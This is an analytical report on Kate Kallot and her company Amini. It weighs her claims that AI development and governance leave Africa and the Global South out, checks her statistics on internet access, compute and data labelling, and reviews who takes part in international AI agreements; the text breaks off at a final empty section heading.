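# Kate Kallot on who shapes AI governance and the exclusion of African voices

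## Who Kate Kallot is and what Kallot has said in public

Kate Kallot is the founder and chief executive of Amini, a Nairobi company that builds data systems and small data centres for governments and businesses in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South, Kallot's term for Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. Before founding Amini in 2022, Kallot worked for the chip companies Intel, Arm and Nvidia. Since early 2025 Kallot has argued in an essay, speeches and interviews that a few rich or powerful countries build and steer artificial intelligence, while Africa supplies data and labour and owns little of the result.

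That is partly an argument about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that determine how people build and use AI. Much of international AI governance is norm-setting, which means agreeing on shared rules and standards before binding law exists, or instead of it. A recent example is the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. In the speech *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026), the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said leaders from more than 160 countries talked there for two days. The ITU, a UN agency, coordinated the meeting with UNESCO.

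People who work on AI governance disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. Present harms are the damage AI already causes or worsens, such as bias, exploited labour and the loss of local languages. Frontier risk is the danger that the most capable models will cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. Sam Jacobs, the editor in chief of TIME, touched on both in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), which introduced the magazine's first such list. Jacobs quoted a statement by hundreds of scientists and executives that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and also mentioned the often hidden human labour that makes language models safer to use.

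### From chip companies to Amini

In a July 2025 keynote, Kallot described working at Intel, then Arm, then Nvidia, according to a transcript published by the policy site Digital Watch, *AI in Africa* (2025). Kallot put the total at more than 15 years in big technology companies, which may be generous. According to NVIDIA's staff biography, *Kate Kallot*, Kallot had spent close to a decade at semiconductor companies before joining Nvidia, so a total of more than 15 years would require at least five at Nvidia.

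As head of emerging areas at Nvidia, Kallot ran alliances and developer relations (helping outside programmers build on a company's products) for emerging markets. Nvidia's Brazilian blog lists a post beneath Kallot's biography about Emerging Chapters, an Nvidia programme to encourage AI innovation in developing countries. Kallot's interest in who gets to build AI therefore seems to predate Amini.

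BitcoinKE, a cryptocurrency news site, also lists Kallot as co-founder and chief impact officer of Mara, a pan-African cryptocurrency exchange, a job Kallot did not mention in the keynote. UN Global Compact's *Kate Kallot* lists Kallot as a vice-chair of the International Chamber of Commerce's environment and energy commission and a member of an AI advisory council at the accounting firm EY.

### What Amini sells

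Amini started out in environmental data. In late 2023, its stated mission was to become the single source of trusted environmental data in Africa (Disrupt Africa, 2023). Its product combined satellite data with machine learning to monitor things like soil health, water use, floods and crops, according to Via Satellite's *Africa's Amini Raises Additional $4 Million to Launch Environmental Space Data Platform* (2023).

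The catalogue in November 2026 is very different. On its website, Amini offers governments and enterprises a "stack" of seven layers. The bottom layer consists of modular data centres that run on renewable power inside the customer's borders. The next two are a private wireless network and a cloud platform that routes each AI task according to the sensitivity of the data, the cost, and the country's rules about where data may go. Above these are AI models that turn paper archives and old maps into machine-readable records, a platform through which departments share data, and software that lets AI agents work across ministries with permissions and audit trails. The top layer consists of finished tools, which are chat assistants for citizens and workspaces where civil servants draft policy.

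Amini describes what it sells as sovereignty. Data sovereignty means a country's control over where its data is kept, who may use it and who profits from it, and Amini extends the idea to compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Kallot's public argument is therefore largely the same as Amini's sales pitch, and a government that accepts the case for owning its AI infrastructure is more likely to become a customer. This overlap doesn't make the argument wrong, and Kallot quite possibly founded the company because of it.

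It is harder to establish how much of the catalogue is in use. Barfield (2025), in *Nairobi startup's bid to be 'operating system for global South'*, a report for the news agency AFP, listed projects in Barbados, India, Nepal and Cambodia, and a memorandum of understanding with Ivory Coast, which is a weaker commitment than a contract. Barbados is the best-documented case. The island's national records go back to the 1660s and include a large collection on the transatlantic slave trade. Almost all of them exist only on paper, and floods and a fire have already destroyed some. SDGCounting and Kickert (2026), in *Spotlight on Amini*, report that Amini's first job there was to digitise them. In the keynote, Kallot described a second job, a research hub with Amini's first "micro" data centre. Most of this rests on Kallot's own account and a short documentary sponsored by the Project Management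 Institute, so it is decent evidence that the work exists but only weakly indicates how well it has gone.

On 12 May 2026, Amini (2026) announced a larger venture with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and Bull, a computing company owned by the French government. The partners want to sell modular AI data centres to governments, telecom operators, banks and energy companies, and promise deployment in under twelve months. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, praised the deal at a summit in Nairobi. In the trade press, tech.africa's *Amini, Foxconn and Bull form Africa sovereign AI partnership* (2026) treated it as a bet that African institutions will buy and run such equipment themselves instead of renting capacity from the big cloud companies. That seems right, since Amini named no buyer, site or price in its announcement.

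Amini's disclosed funding is small relative to these ambitions. It raised $2 million in March 2023 and $4 million that November, in a round led by Salesforce Ventures and the Female Founders Fund. Barfield reported the same $6 million total in June 2025, along with a staff of 25, and SDGCounting and Kickert still put disclosed funding at about $6 million in November 2026. Amini may have unannounced funding. It may also need little money for the hardware, since its May announcement was about customers who "acquire, install, and operate" the equipment, which suggests that the buyers would bear most of the cost.

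### The two TIME recognitions

Biographies of Kallot nearly always mention TIME, which has honoured Kallot twice, a little over two years apart. The magazine presented Kallot's work quite differently each time.

The first was the TIME100 AI list of 7 September 2023. Naina Bajekal, the editor who led the project, said that TIME had looked for industry leaders, outsiders grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators using AI on social problems. Kallot's entry clearly belongs with the innovators. TIME's profile, *Kate Kallot*, covers missing environmental data and farming. It describes how Amini used satellite images and AI to work out conditions on the ground, down to the square metre. Smallholders could use the results to farm more productively, insurers could insure them with more confidence, and large companies could track conditions before investing. Amini also hoped its monitoring would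 help African countries earn money from the Global North for preserving forests that store carbon.

The profile does not discuss AI governance or frontier risk. The only rules it mentions are American and European ones requiring big companies to disclose climate risks in their supply chains, and it mentions them because they make Amini's data more useful. Although the list included people famous for warning about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Kallot's place on it is evidence of standing in AI for development, not evidence that TIME regarded Kallot in 2023 as a voice on how the world should govern AI.

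Kallot's second recognition was a TIME100 Impact Award. TIME (2025) named four recipients for its first TIME100 Impact Awards in Abu Dhabi and invited them to a gala on 5 December 2025. The other three were the investor Alexis Ohanian, Jamie Salter of Authentic Brands Group and Zak Brown of McLaren Racing, so the prize was for leadership in general, not for AI.

TIME's correspondent Harry Booth wrote two pieces for the occasion, "Why Kate Kallot Is Building AI for the Global South" and "Kate Kallot on Building an AI Future for the Global South". The one-line summaries on his author page, TIME's *Harry Booth*, present Kallot as wanting the Global South to have data, compute and the "power to shape its own AI future", and to share in the benefits of the AI boom. They no longer mention farming or satellites. Power over AI's future is much closer to governance than crop data is, though TIME listed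 it with data and compute, as something a country gets by building. Both headlines about Kallot use the word "building", while a 2024 award piece listed in the awards index, TIME (2026), is headlined "Kay Firth-Butterfield Is Shaping Responsible AI Governance".

TIME also has a business tie to Amini through its owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff. Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, whose venture arm co-led Amini's second funding round. When the 2023 list came out, Jacobs disclosed the Benioffs' and Salesforce's AI investments in general terms. The Amini round became public almost three months after that list and two years before the Impact Award. Nothing suggests that the investment influenced the award, but it makes the award a less independent endorsement than the 2023 listing.

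### The public statements, 2025 to 2026

Kallot had spoken about AI in public before 2025, including on a panel about AI and funding at TIME's first Africa summit in Kigali. Dailymotion hosts a video of the panel. Kallot's statements most relevant to who owns and steers AI begin with an essay in February 2025.

- February 2025: an essay for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers, on why the Global South should own its AI. The *Taipei Times* ran it on 16 February as Kallot (2025), and the vaccine alliance Gavi republished it as Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*.
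- June 2025: the interview with Barfield of AFP, at the Vivatech trade fair in Paris, on practical uses of AI and shared infrastructure.
- 9 July 2025: the keynote "AI in Africa: Beyond the algorithm", on exclusion from AI and what to build in response.
- 26 October 2025: an appearance at the Fortune Global Forum in Riyadh, where Fortune (2025) reported Kallot's forecast that AI would drive growth in African economies.
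- June 2026: an interview with the BBC World Service.
- September 2026: three talks in New York during the week of the UN General Assembly, at the UN's SDG Media Zone, the finals of the MIT Solve challenge and the Clinton Global Initiative.

The keynote took place at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists a session with the same title at the same time, 10:40 to 11:00. The summit was a venue for setting norms as well as showcasing technology. ITU (2025) said the summit boosted collaboration on AI governance, skills and standards, and counted more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries across the summit and a companion UN event.

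The essay and the keynote are Kallot's fullest statements, but they should not count as separate evidence of Kallot's thinking because much of the speech is the essay read aloud. In both, Kallot cites the figure of 2.6 billion unconnected people, advises against chasing the largest models and supercomputers, and promises that a "data-rich, community-driven" AI ecosystem in the Global South will benefit everyone. The transcript of the speech is rough, and one sentence near the end makes no sense, so the essay is the more reliable source for Kallot's exact wording.

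### From climate data to ownership

The emphasis changed gradually between the two TIME honours, as descriptions of the company by Amini and Kallot's hosts show. After the 2023 list, UBS still introduced Amini in an interview as a platform specialising in African environmental data. In the UN Global Compact biography, from 2024 or later, Amini builds "data infrastructure for Africa and the Global South", but the purpose is still to regenerate natural capital. In June 2025 Barfield found crop insurance and water for Moroccan dairy farms on Amini's website, while Kallot was telling AFP that the company should become "the operating system for the Global South". MWC Barcelona's *Kate Kallot*, a later speaker biography that mentions the Impact Award, describes the product as "sovereign data infrastructure" that lets nations own their data and make money from it. In May 2026 Amini was calling itself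 a sovereign AI infrastructure company.

Some of this is surely marketing, since demand for sovereign AI has grown and start-ups follow demand. Climate resilience, the earlier theme, was still among Amini's aims in the 2025 keynote. Kallot's diagnosis also hardly changed. Kallot told TIME in 2023 that a lack of data was one reason Africa had developed more slowly than the Global North, and in 2026 was still telling governments to start by finding out what data they have.

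Kallot's account of who the data is for did change. In the 2023 profile, the natural users of Amini's data included foreign investors and companies with African supply chains, and their confidence was part of the benefit to Africa. At MIT Solve in September 2026, Kallot called data "the last resource that we are being asked to export raw". The problem Kallot described had shifted from the scarcity of data to control over it, and Kallot's subject had moved from agriculture and climate towards who decides what AI becomes.

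## The argument that AI leaves Africa out, and the evidence for it

Kallot first argues that AI models learn mostly from text on the internet, so they learn almost nothing from people who are offline. Young people in Kenya or the Philippines who could build something better instead label data for foreign companies. Anyone who tries to build needs compute, and a few countries and companies hold most of it. The shortages of data, skilled workers and compute also make one another worse. Without compute nearby, it is hard to train a model in a local language, and the graduates who might have trained it take labelling work or leave.

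Most of this survives a check, though several of the figures need correcting and the charge that it all happens "by design" needs narrowing.

### Who is offline

Kallot says that 2.6 billion people are offline. In the essay that Gavi republished, she describes them as a third of humanity, but Digital Watch's transcript of her keynote has "close to half". The essay's fraction is more reliable, because the ITU estimated that 68% of people were online in 2024, which leaves about a third offline (Satariano and Mozur, 2025, in a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald).

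The ITU has since lowered its count of people offline. In *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), it raised its estimate of people online in 2024 to 5.8 billion, leaving roughly 2.3 billion offline. The latest figures, from ITU (2026), are 6.3 billion people online and 2 billion offline, with the offline group making up 24% of the world. The 2.6 billion figure is now about 30% too high, and "close to half" is roughly double the true share.

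The African figures are far worse, and Kallot's argument would be stronger if she led with them. Only 36% of Africans were online in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Kallot said at the Fortune forum that nearly a billion Africans were offline (Ma, 2025, *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*). That is about right for a continent of some 1.5 billion people, and it means Africa has under a fifth of the world's population but nearly half of the people who are offline.

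### From offline to invisible

Lack of internet access explains less of Africa's underrepresentation in AI models than Kallot suggests. On the ITU's figures, Africans made up roughly 9% of the world's internet users in 2025. Yet less than 1% of widely used training data reflects African linguistic contexts, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which works on AI for African languages and wrote Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. The hub cites no source for that figure, so it is only a rough guide. But even if the true share were several times higher, African languages would still make up a much smaller share of the data than Africans do of internet users. A likely reason is that many Africans write online in English, French or Portuguese, the languages of much schooling and government. Connecting the remaining billion people would therefore not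 be enough on its own to bring languages such as Hausa or Sango into the models.

We also can't tell how badly a model performs in a language from that language's small share of the training data. Satariano and Mozur reported that the most used chatbots are more proficient and accurate in English and Chinese, but gave no measure of the gap. The direct test is to ask one model the same questions in English and in several African languages, then compare the scores. Clean translations would probably overstate how well the model works in everyday use, since many people switch languages mid-sentence or speak a dialect. The Masakhane hub has a project, "Benchmarking in the Wild", to test models under those conditions.

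Scores in African languages will probably rise as models improve, because models can apply much of what they learn in one language to another. That would weaken the claim that AI cannot serve people who speak those languages, but it would do much less to answer Kallot's complaint about knowledge. A model could explain a planting method in flawless Hausa based entirely on English-language sources about other places. It would still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down or that exists only on paper.

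Kallot's fear of cultural erasure is also most persuasive here. In the keynote Kallot warned that AI could be "the final pin to erasing centuries of our knowledge systems". This would presumably happen gradually, as people rely on tools that work best in English and carry mostly Western content, and use their own languages and sources less. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Kallot offers no measurement of it. Kallot also told Barfield that leaving data to be processed abroad risks erasing a country's culture, but this confuses where data is processed with what a model learns. A model trained in Texas on plenty of Sango text would handle the language better than one trained in Bangui on none.

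AI can also serve communities that are often left out. In an AI Now Institute interview, the journalist Karen Hao described how Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive of older speakers, because few people had both the language skills and the time to do it by hand. The station kept the recordings away from big technology companies throughout.

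### Where a paper record drops out

The paper archive in Barbados shows how a record can fail to reach an AI model. Barbados is in the Caribbean, but a land register in Bangui would have to go through the same steps to reach one.

AI can't use records that no longer exist, however good it becomes. In June 2024 lightning started a fire at the national archives that destroyed a two-storey block. Parris (2024) reported in *Historic documents destroyed in fire at Archives Department* that staff salvaged only a few of the records inside. The losses included papers of the city council and of the vestries, which ran the island's parishes. Damaged pages may be recoverable, but conservators must freeze them for at least a month before extracting what they can, and some need six months or a year (Nation News, 2025). In December 2025 the government was still preparing to open its new digitisation facility,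 Graham (2025) reported in *Govt aims to open upgraded Archives site after fire*.

Next, software has to turn the scan into text. In its application to MIT Solve, Amini claims 99% accuracy on typed pages and 95% on handwriting. If 95% is the share of letters read correctly, and the errors are random, the software would get a six-letter surname right only about 74% of the time. In a register of enslaved people, where a name may be the only record of someone's life, a person would have to check the results.

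Then the archive's owner has to decide who may use the text. If Barbados keeps it on a government server, as a believer in data sovereignty might advise, foreign developers cannot train on it, and the gaps in their models remain. If Barbados publishes it, those developers can use it for free. At this step a country has to trade ownership against visibility, which Kallot tends to present as one goal. As a middle course, the country could let a local assistant search the archive whenever someone asks a question, which requires no training on the records. Better models help with that search and with reading old handwriting.

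Even a perfect digital copy of slave trade records would give a partial view, because officials and slaveholders wrote most of them and recorded little of what the people listed in them knew.

Satellite images can also leave out African farmers because they are too coarse for small fields. Digitalic's *La ribellione dell'AI Africana e i satelliti che non ti vedono* (2026) describes how Landsat, the American satellite programme, suits huge single-crop fields in the United States but blurs African plots, which often cover less than a hectare and mix several crops. The article exaggerates in reducing such a field to a single confused pixel. Landsat's pixels are 30 metres across, so a one-hectare field fills about eleven, although many of them will include some of the neighbour's land. Kallot complains in the same article that countries of the Global North own and control climate data. Landsat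 is an awkward example of that, since its images are free for anyone to use and the farmer's problem is their resolution.

### Graduates who label data

Data labelling is the low-paid work of tagging text or images so that models can learn from them. Critics of the industry often focus on how companies treat the workers, and The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinationals to protect them and answer for their wellbeing. Kallot objects more to the waste of their training. She said in BBC's *Kate Kallot, AI founder* (2026) that young people who studied computer science end up in labelling jobs "at the bottom of the value chain, where the least value is created".

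Kallot is broadly right about where data workers live. The overwhelming majority are in the Global South, including Kenya, India, Brazil and the Philippines, according to RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, though the United States has more than any other single country. It is much less clear how many of them have computing degrees. Kallot says "a lot" or "some" and gives no number.

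Kallot told Barfield that these graduates "lack the opportunity to practice their craft". A labelling job is surely better than no job for many people, but that doesn't fully answer her objection. It matters more what else a computer science graduate in Nairobi can do, which depends partly on investment and computing hardware. Satariano and Mozur reported a UN finding that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of global investment in AI. They also spoke to Nicolás Wolovick, a professor in Argentina whose best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe because the chips are there.

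### Who holds the compute

According to Digital Watch's transcript of the keynote, Kallot said 90% of data centre capacity "still sits in two countries", the United States and China, with most of the rest in Europe. Two studies from the months before the keynote found similar figures, but neither measured all data centre capacity.

The first is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of large AI clusters by location and found about 75% in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025, which together make 90%. But the study left out ordinary data centres and covered only a minority of AI clusters. *US vs China*, a website that reuses the data, puts the coverage at 10–20% of global cluster performance. Epoch AI also warned that an apparent surge in China's share to about 40% in early 2022 might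 only reflect missing data.

The second is an Oxford census of places where customers can rent AI chips in the cloud. The researchers looked through the websites of nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the market, according to Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's paper on compute sovereignty. They found 132 hubs with AI chips. American companies operated 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies together ran 95%. But ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 26 hubs were located in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, which puts only 36% in the United States and China together. Counting hubs understates the American share, because a huge site counts the same as a small one.

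Kallot's figure probably comes from the census. A few weeks before the keynote, in an article that also quoted Kallot, Satariano and Mozur wrote that American and Chinese companies "operate more than 90%" of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. The rest in that count are all European, which fits Kallot's aside about Europe. If this is the source, the wording changed from "operate", which describes who runs the data centres, to "sits in", which describes location.

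Kallot's argument is about control, so the correct version arguably suits it better. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Kenya, the computing power is in Africa, but an American company still sets the terms. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

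Africa has almost 19% of the world's people but only about 1% of its data centre capacity. Kallot puts the share below 1%, while the research firm Xalam Analytics, cited by Barfield, put it at 1% in 2024. Africa's share of AI chips may well be even lower. The Oxford census found rentable AI compute in only one African country, South Africa, though it left out smaller local providers. Satariano and Mozur, citing a survey of the largest supercomputers, reported that Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has more computing power than all African-owned facilities combined. One African company, Cassava, was spending $500 million on five AI data centres but expected them to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand.

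Two of Kallot's other numbers have much weaker support. She told Barfield that only 2% of African data is processed on the continent, but gave no source and did not explain what counts as data or processing. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents its compute abroad, and its staff cram their work into the morning while American programmers sleep. Cases like this make it plausible that little African data is processed on the continent, but they can't support a figure as exact as 2%. Ma reported that Kallot also predicted in Riyadh that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy within five years. That is about as much as the whole continent produces in a year, so the prediction is best treated as a hope.

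### The comparison with colonial extraction

In the keynote, Kallot connected this comparison to family history, describing a grandfather, born under French rule in what is now the Central African Republic, who wondered why a country so rich in resources and talent stayed poor. Kallot's answer is that the region exports what it has in raw form and others profit from processing it. "Africa has always been the source, never the refinery", Kallot said at MIT Solve, according to SDGCounting and Kickert. Applied to AI, the argument is that data and cheap labour are the raw materials, which foreign companies turn into models and sell back to the countries that supplied them.

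The leaders of Te Hiku Media draw the same parallel. Hao quoted them in the AI Now Institute interview: "They took our land and then tried to sell it back to us." They see the same thing happening now with data. But Hao also argued that calling poor countries "data rich" invites more extraction, because it encourages them to offer their data in exchange for being included. Kallot also wants a "data-rich" Global South, but one that refines the data at home.

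The parallel is weaker for data than for labour, because a country that exports copper no longer has it, while a country whose texts a company copies loses only payment and bargaining power. Kallot's complaint that African data is taken without payment is also in tension with her complaint that African languages and knowledge are nearly absent from the training data. Both can be true of different people, since Africans who are online supply data for free while those offline supply none. But the less African data there is in the training data, the less it can have contributed to the value of today's models.

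Labelling fits the colonial comparison better. Companies need the work, and the people who do it live in poorer countries and own no part of what they help to make. But colonial rulers often forced people to work, whereas labellers sign contracts, though they have few alternatives. Hao would reply that colonialism is one reason they have so few.

### Exclusion "by design"

Kallot opened the keynote by saying that whole regions risked being left out of the future, and that this was happening "by design". Taken literally, this would mean that someone wants to exclude them. The best evidence for such intent is American trade policy. Satariano and Mozur reported that the Biden and Trump administrations both used export restrictions to control which countries could buy advanced chips, and that Kenya was missing from a list of countries with open access only months after its president attended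 a state dinner at the White House. The US government left Kenya off deliberately, but Kallot does not rely on this example. She told Barfield that the chip conflict between the United States and China had so far had little effect on emerging economies.

Commercial incentives explain most of the rest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Satariano and Mozur that the company chooses sites largely by market need, electricity and skilled labour. Many places in Africa lack reliable power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled these decisions and found that the speed of getting power matters most. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so it would be worth paying double the US price for electricity to open a year earlier. On those figures, a company would build elsewhere even if it had no intention of excluding Africa.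 Developers likewise have more to gain from improving a model in the languages of customers who can pay.

"By design" is defensible in a looser sense. People chose the training data, the languages to test and the sites to build on with other customers in mind, and they almost certainly noticed who was missing. The evidence supports a charge of indifference much better than a charge of intent. Exclusion through indifference is also harder to fix, because a government can reverse an export rule in a day, while a weak power grid and a shortage of paying customers would keep data centres away for years.

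## What Kallot asks for, and who is present when AI rules are made

Kallot responds to that indifference mostly by urging countries to build their own AI capacity. In the essay that Gavi republished, she asks governments to teach coding in schools, as Vietnam does from third grade, and to support start-ups through tax policy and public programmes, as Singapore has. She wants local developers to make their own models and open-source tools while still drawing on what is useful from the Global North. Her example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that challenged OpenAI through efficiency instead of scale. She also wants poorer countries to pool their resources, with some hosting data centres and others running smaller processing sites.

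Kallot devotes one sentence of her roughly 800-word essay to global rules. She writes that communities and technologists in the Global South "should engage in efforts to shape global AI ethics, localization, and governance". She adds that this requires equitable partnerships, but doesn't say which forums they should join or what they should ask for. She then advises them to turn down initiatives that limit their freedom to develop their own technology.

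The keynote has the same balance. In Digital Watch's transcript, Kallot urges countries to "demand that critical AI solutions serve our purposes" and to reject products that don't. Code for Africa, a network of journalists and technologists, goes further in Partnership on AI's *African communities are leading the responsible AI conversation at RightsCon*, where it also rejects imported governance frameworks that ignore African contexts. Kallot made no requests of the UN, although she was speaking at a UN summit whose agenda included AI standards.

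There is a decent case for building AI capacity first, since a country with no data centres, models or large market has little it can withhold in negotiations. But building data centres and training staff takes years, and governments and companies are agreeing on rules now. Building also doesn't settle every question, since Barbados could own every server on the island and still have no say in how OpenAI tests a model before releasing it.

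### Kallot's later statements and advisory seats

When Kallot shared a stage in Nairobi with the presidents of Kenya and France in May 2026, she talked about infrastructure and returning talent rather than AI rules. She said Africans and the French could build together, and that this would be "writing our own AI economy, not negotiating to be part of someone else", according to the transcript in FindTube's *Africa’s future is here!* The transcript is machine-made and unreliable on details (it lists Amini's partners in a newly announced deal as "Safaricom and Bill", almost certainly Foxconn and Bull), but the preference for building over negotiating is consistent with her other statements.

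Kallot grew up in Paris, but her best-known text in the French-language press is the same essay, which the Moroccan site Médias24 published on 25 February 2025 as *Les pays du Sud doivent s’approprier la révolution de l’IA*. This version adds no proposals on governance.

Kallot's advisory seats are at business organisations, the International Chamber of Commerce and EY. Her UN Global Compact biography says she also regularly advises intergovernmental organisations on technology and social impact, but does not name them. The World Governments Summit lists her as a participant in a February 2024 roundtable on AI in public services, whose other participants included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. These roles give her access to officials and executives, but none is a seat on a body that writes AI rules.

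The organisers of the MWC trade fair listed Kallot for a panel on representation in March 2026. Their description of the panel, in MWC Barcelona's *The Voice of the Global South*, mentions governments demanding more weight in global institutions and new norms on data and technology. The same week, Devex published a podcast with Kallot and Barbados's technology minister, Jonathan Reid. According to Cheney (2026), in *How the global south can finance AI infrastructure on its own terms*, it was about how small countries could regain financial and data sovereignty over AI.

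### The quarrel over frugal AI

Kallot names frugal AI as one kind of initiative she would refuse. The term means AI that uses no more computing power and energy than its task needs. In the essay, she groups it with "green AI" and objects that both movements imply developers in the Global South "can't be trusted to make sustainable choices".

Kallot may have had the AI Action Summit in Paris in mind. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had just recommended frugal AI in a commentary for Project Syndicate, which also distributed Kallot's essay. Project Syndicate's *Anne Bouverot* dates the commentary to 7 February 2025. The summit ended on 11 February, and Kallot's essay was in print by the 13th. However, Kallot mentions neither Bouverot nor the summit, and both terms were in use well before the summit.

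Bouverot's proposal was also quite mild, and Kallot could have agreed with most of it. Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, worried about AI's energy use and recommended "encouraging more frugal AI, defining new standards", and investing in infrastructure that needs less energy. Frugality and standards are separate items, so Bouverot did not propose making frugal AI a standard. The commentary also called for every country to have access to "sovereign and secure AI", and said that people everywhere wanted to take a real part in developing AI instead of being customers.

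Kallot defends African developers on the grounds that they have taken up edge AI, which runs small models on cheap devices close to where people use them. Edge AI is a form of frugal AI, and Kallot helped lead the movement for it while at Arm. She has praised constraint as a source of creativity, and Ecofin Agency's *Celina Lee on Africa’s Path to Efficient and Relevant AI Solutions* (2025) similarly credits scarcity with producing lean African systems that can compete with foreign ones.

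So the objection must be to who is giving the advice. Bouverot recommended that the world use AI that consumes less energy, while promoting France's abundant low-carbon electricity and warning Europe against "excessive caution". Macron used the summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI. A developer in Nairobi who already works with very little might well resent being told by them to show restraint.

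Whether a frugality norm would harm poorer countries depends on its form. If companies had to publish the energy their models use per query, small African models would compare well with the largest American ones. If development banks refused to finance data centres above a certain size, the rule would restrict only countries that need to borrow. Kallot's complaint would be strong against the second rule, but Bouverot did not propose anything like it.

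The quarrel does not seem to have lasted. By May 2026 Amini had partnered with Bull, a French state-owned company, and Kallot was promoting their data centres as energy efficient. The quarrel still shows why taking part matters, because a vague word like "frugal" can become either rule, depending on who is there when officials write the details.

### Who has signed what

The usual evidence that poorer countries are absent when AI rules are made comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General set up. The body checked which countries were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. Another 21 were party to just one, according to UNCTAD's slides on the count.

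The seven countries included in all seven initiatives in the sample were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which make up the G7. The sample, which CAS Strategies lists, includes a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been included in all seven. It also includes principles from the OECD and the G20, which have limited membership too.

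The 118 figure is more informative, since it covers 61% of UN members, but the choice of initiatives affects it too. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, the agreements on which poorer countries had a vote. It also did not count a country as a participant just for belonging to the African Union or the EU. The count therefore shows exclusion from the initiatives that rich countries started, which is narrower than exclusion from AI governance altogether.

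The seven include Canada and Japan but not China, which also complicates the idea that the United States, Europe and China run everything. Kallot's three-way picture describes who owns compute much better than it describes who signs declarations.

African attendance has grown since the first of the big summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration on AI safety. The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with participants from more than 100 countries according to the official text, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says that Kenya took part in the preparations. According to Atlas Movement's *AI Regulation Must Overcome Great Power Rivalry* (2025), 60 countries and the African Union Commission signed the declaration.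 Under the advisory body's counting rule, the Commission's signature would not have added any African countries to the tally.

The summit series then moved to New Delhi in February 2026, its first time in the Global South. That July, leaders from most of the world's countries came to the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The UN also has a new 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly resolution that created it allows no more than two members of any one nationality, so American and Chinese scientists cannot fill it. At the UN, at least, including governments in the discussions is no longer the main problem.

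Attending can still be hard for everyone else. Canada refused visas to dozens of African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2018, and turned down more in 2019. Partly for this reason, the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020. The pandemic forced that meeting online, and ICLR did not meet in Africa until 2023, in Kigali. These were scientific meetings, and a minister travelling to a summit is unlikely to have the same trouble. But delegations rely on independent researchers for technical arguments, and a government whose experts can't travel will be worse prepared.

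### Being present and having influence

Signing an agreement is weak evidence that a delegation influenced it. It is stronger evidence if the delegation changed the text or could have hurt the agreement by walking away. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, and their refusal became one of the main facts about the summit. Paraguay was missing from the process, and its absence probably drew little reaction beyond a complaint from the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC.

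People concerned with the Global South criticized the summit's declaration. TEDIC's *AI Action Summit* called the declaration vague and unenforceable, although it did mention bridging digital divides. One participant in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had missed its chance to address the global inequalities that AI is worsening. Anything African delegates won in Paris was in a non-binding text.

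American policy limits what anyone can win at these meetings. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion piece in Arab News, summarises the US position after Delhi as supporting voluntary coordination but rejecting binding global governance. Even a fully representative forum would have limited effect if it couldn't bind the country with the most powerful AI companies. The EU can make companies follow its AI law as a condition of selling there. No African country has a market big enough to do that alone, and a common African position would help more than extra delegates.

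African organisations make specific requests. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asked the Geneva dialogue to avoid detailed rules, collect good practices that countries can adapt, and seek firm red lines, ideally through a convention on AI and "human and peoples' rights". The centre concedes that such commitments would be hard to implement in the current political climate. The phrase "human and peoples' rights" comes from the African Union's human rights charter, so its appearance in a UN text would be fairly good evidence of African influence.

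Timing also matters. An African participant writing in Globethics' *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?* said the purpose of a fellowship trip to Geneva was to contribute while the conversations are still taking shape, "not after decisions have already been made". African governments could also agree on a position before they arrive. They might do this through the Africa AI Council, which works under the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa. The council held its first in-person meeting in March 2026, on the sidelines of the MWC fair in Barcelona, according to TechAfrica News' *MWC Barcelona 2026 Post-Show Report* (2026).

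### Amini's interest in the remedies

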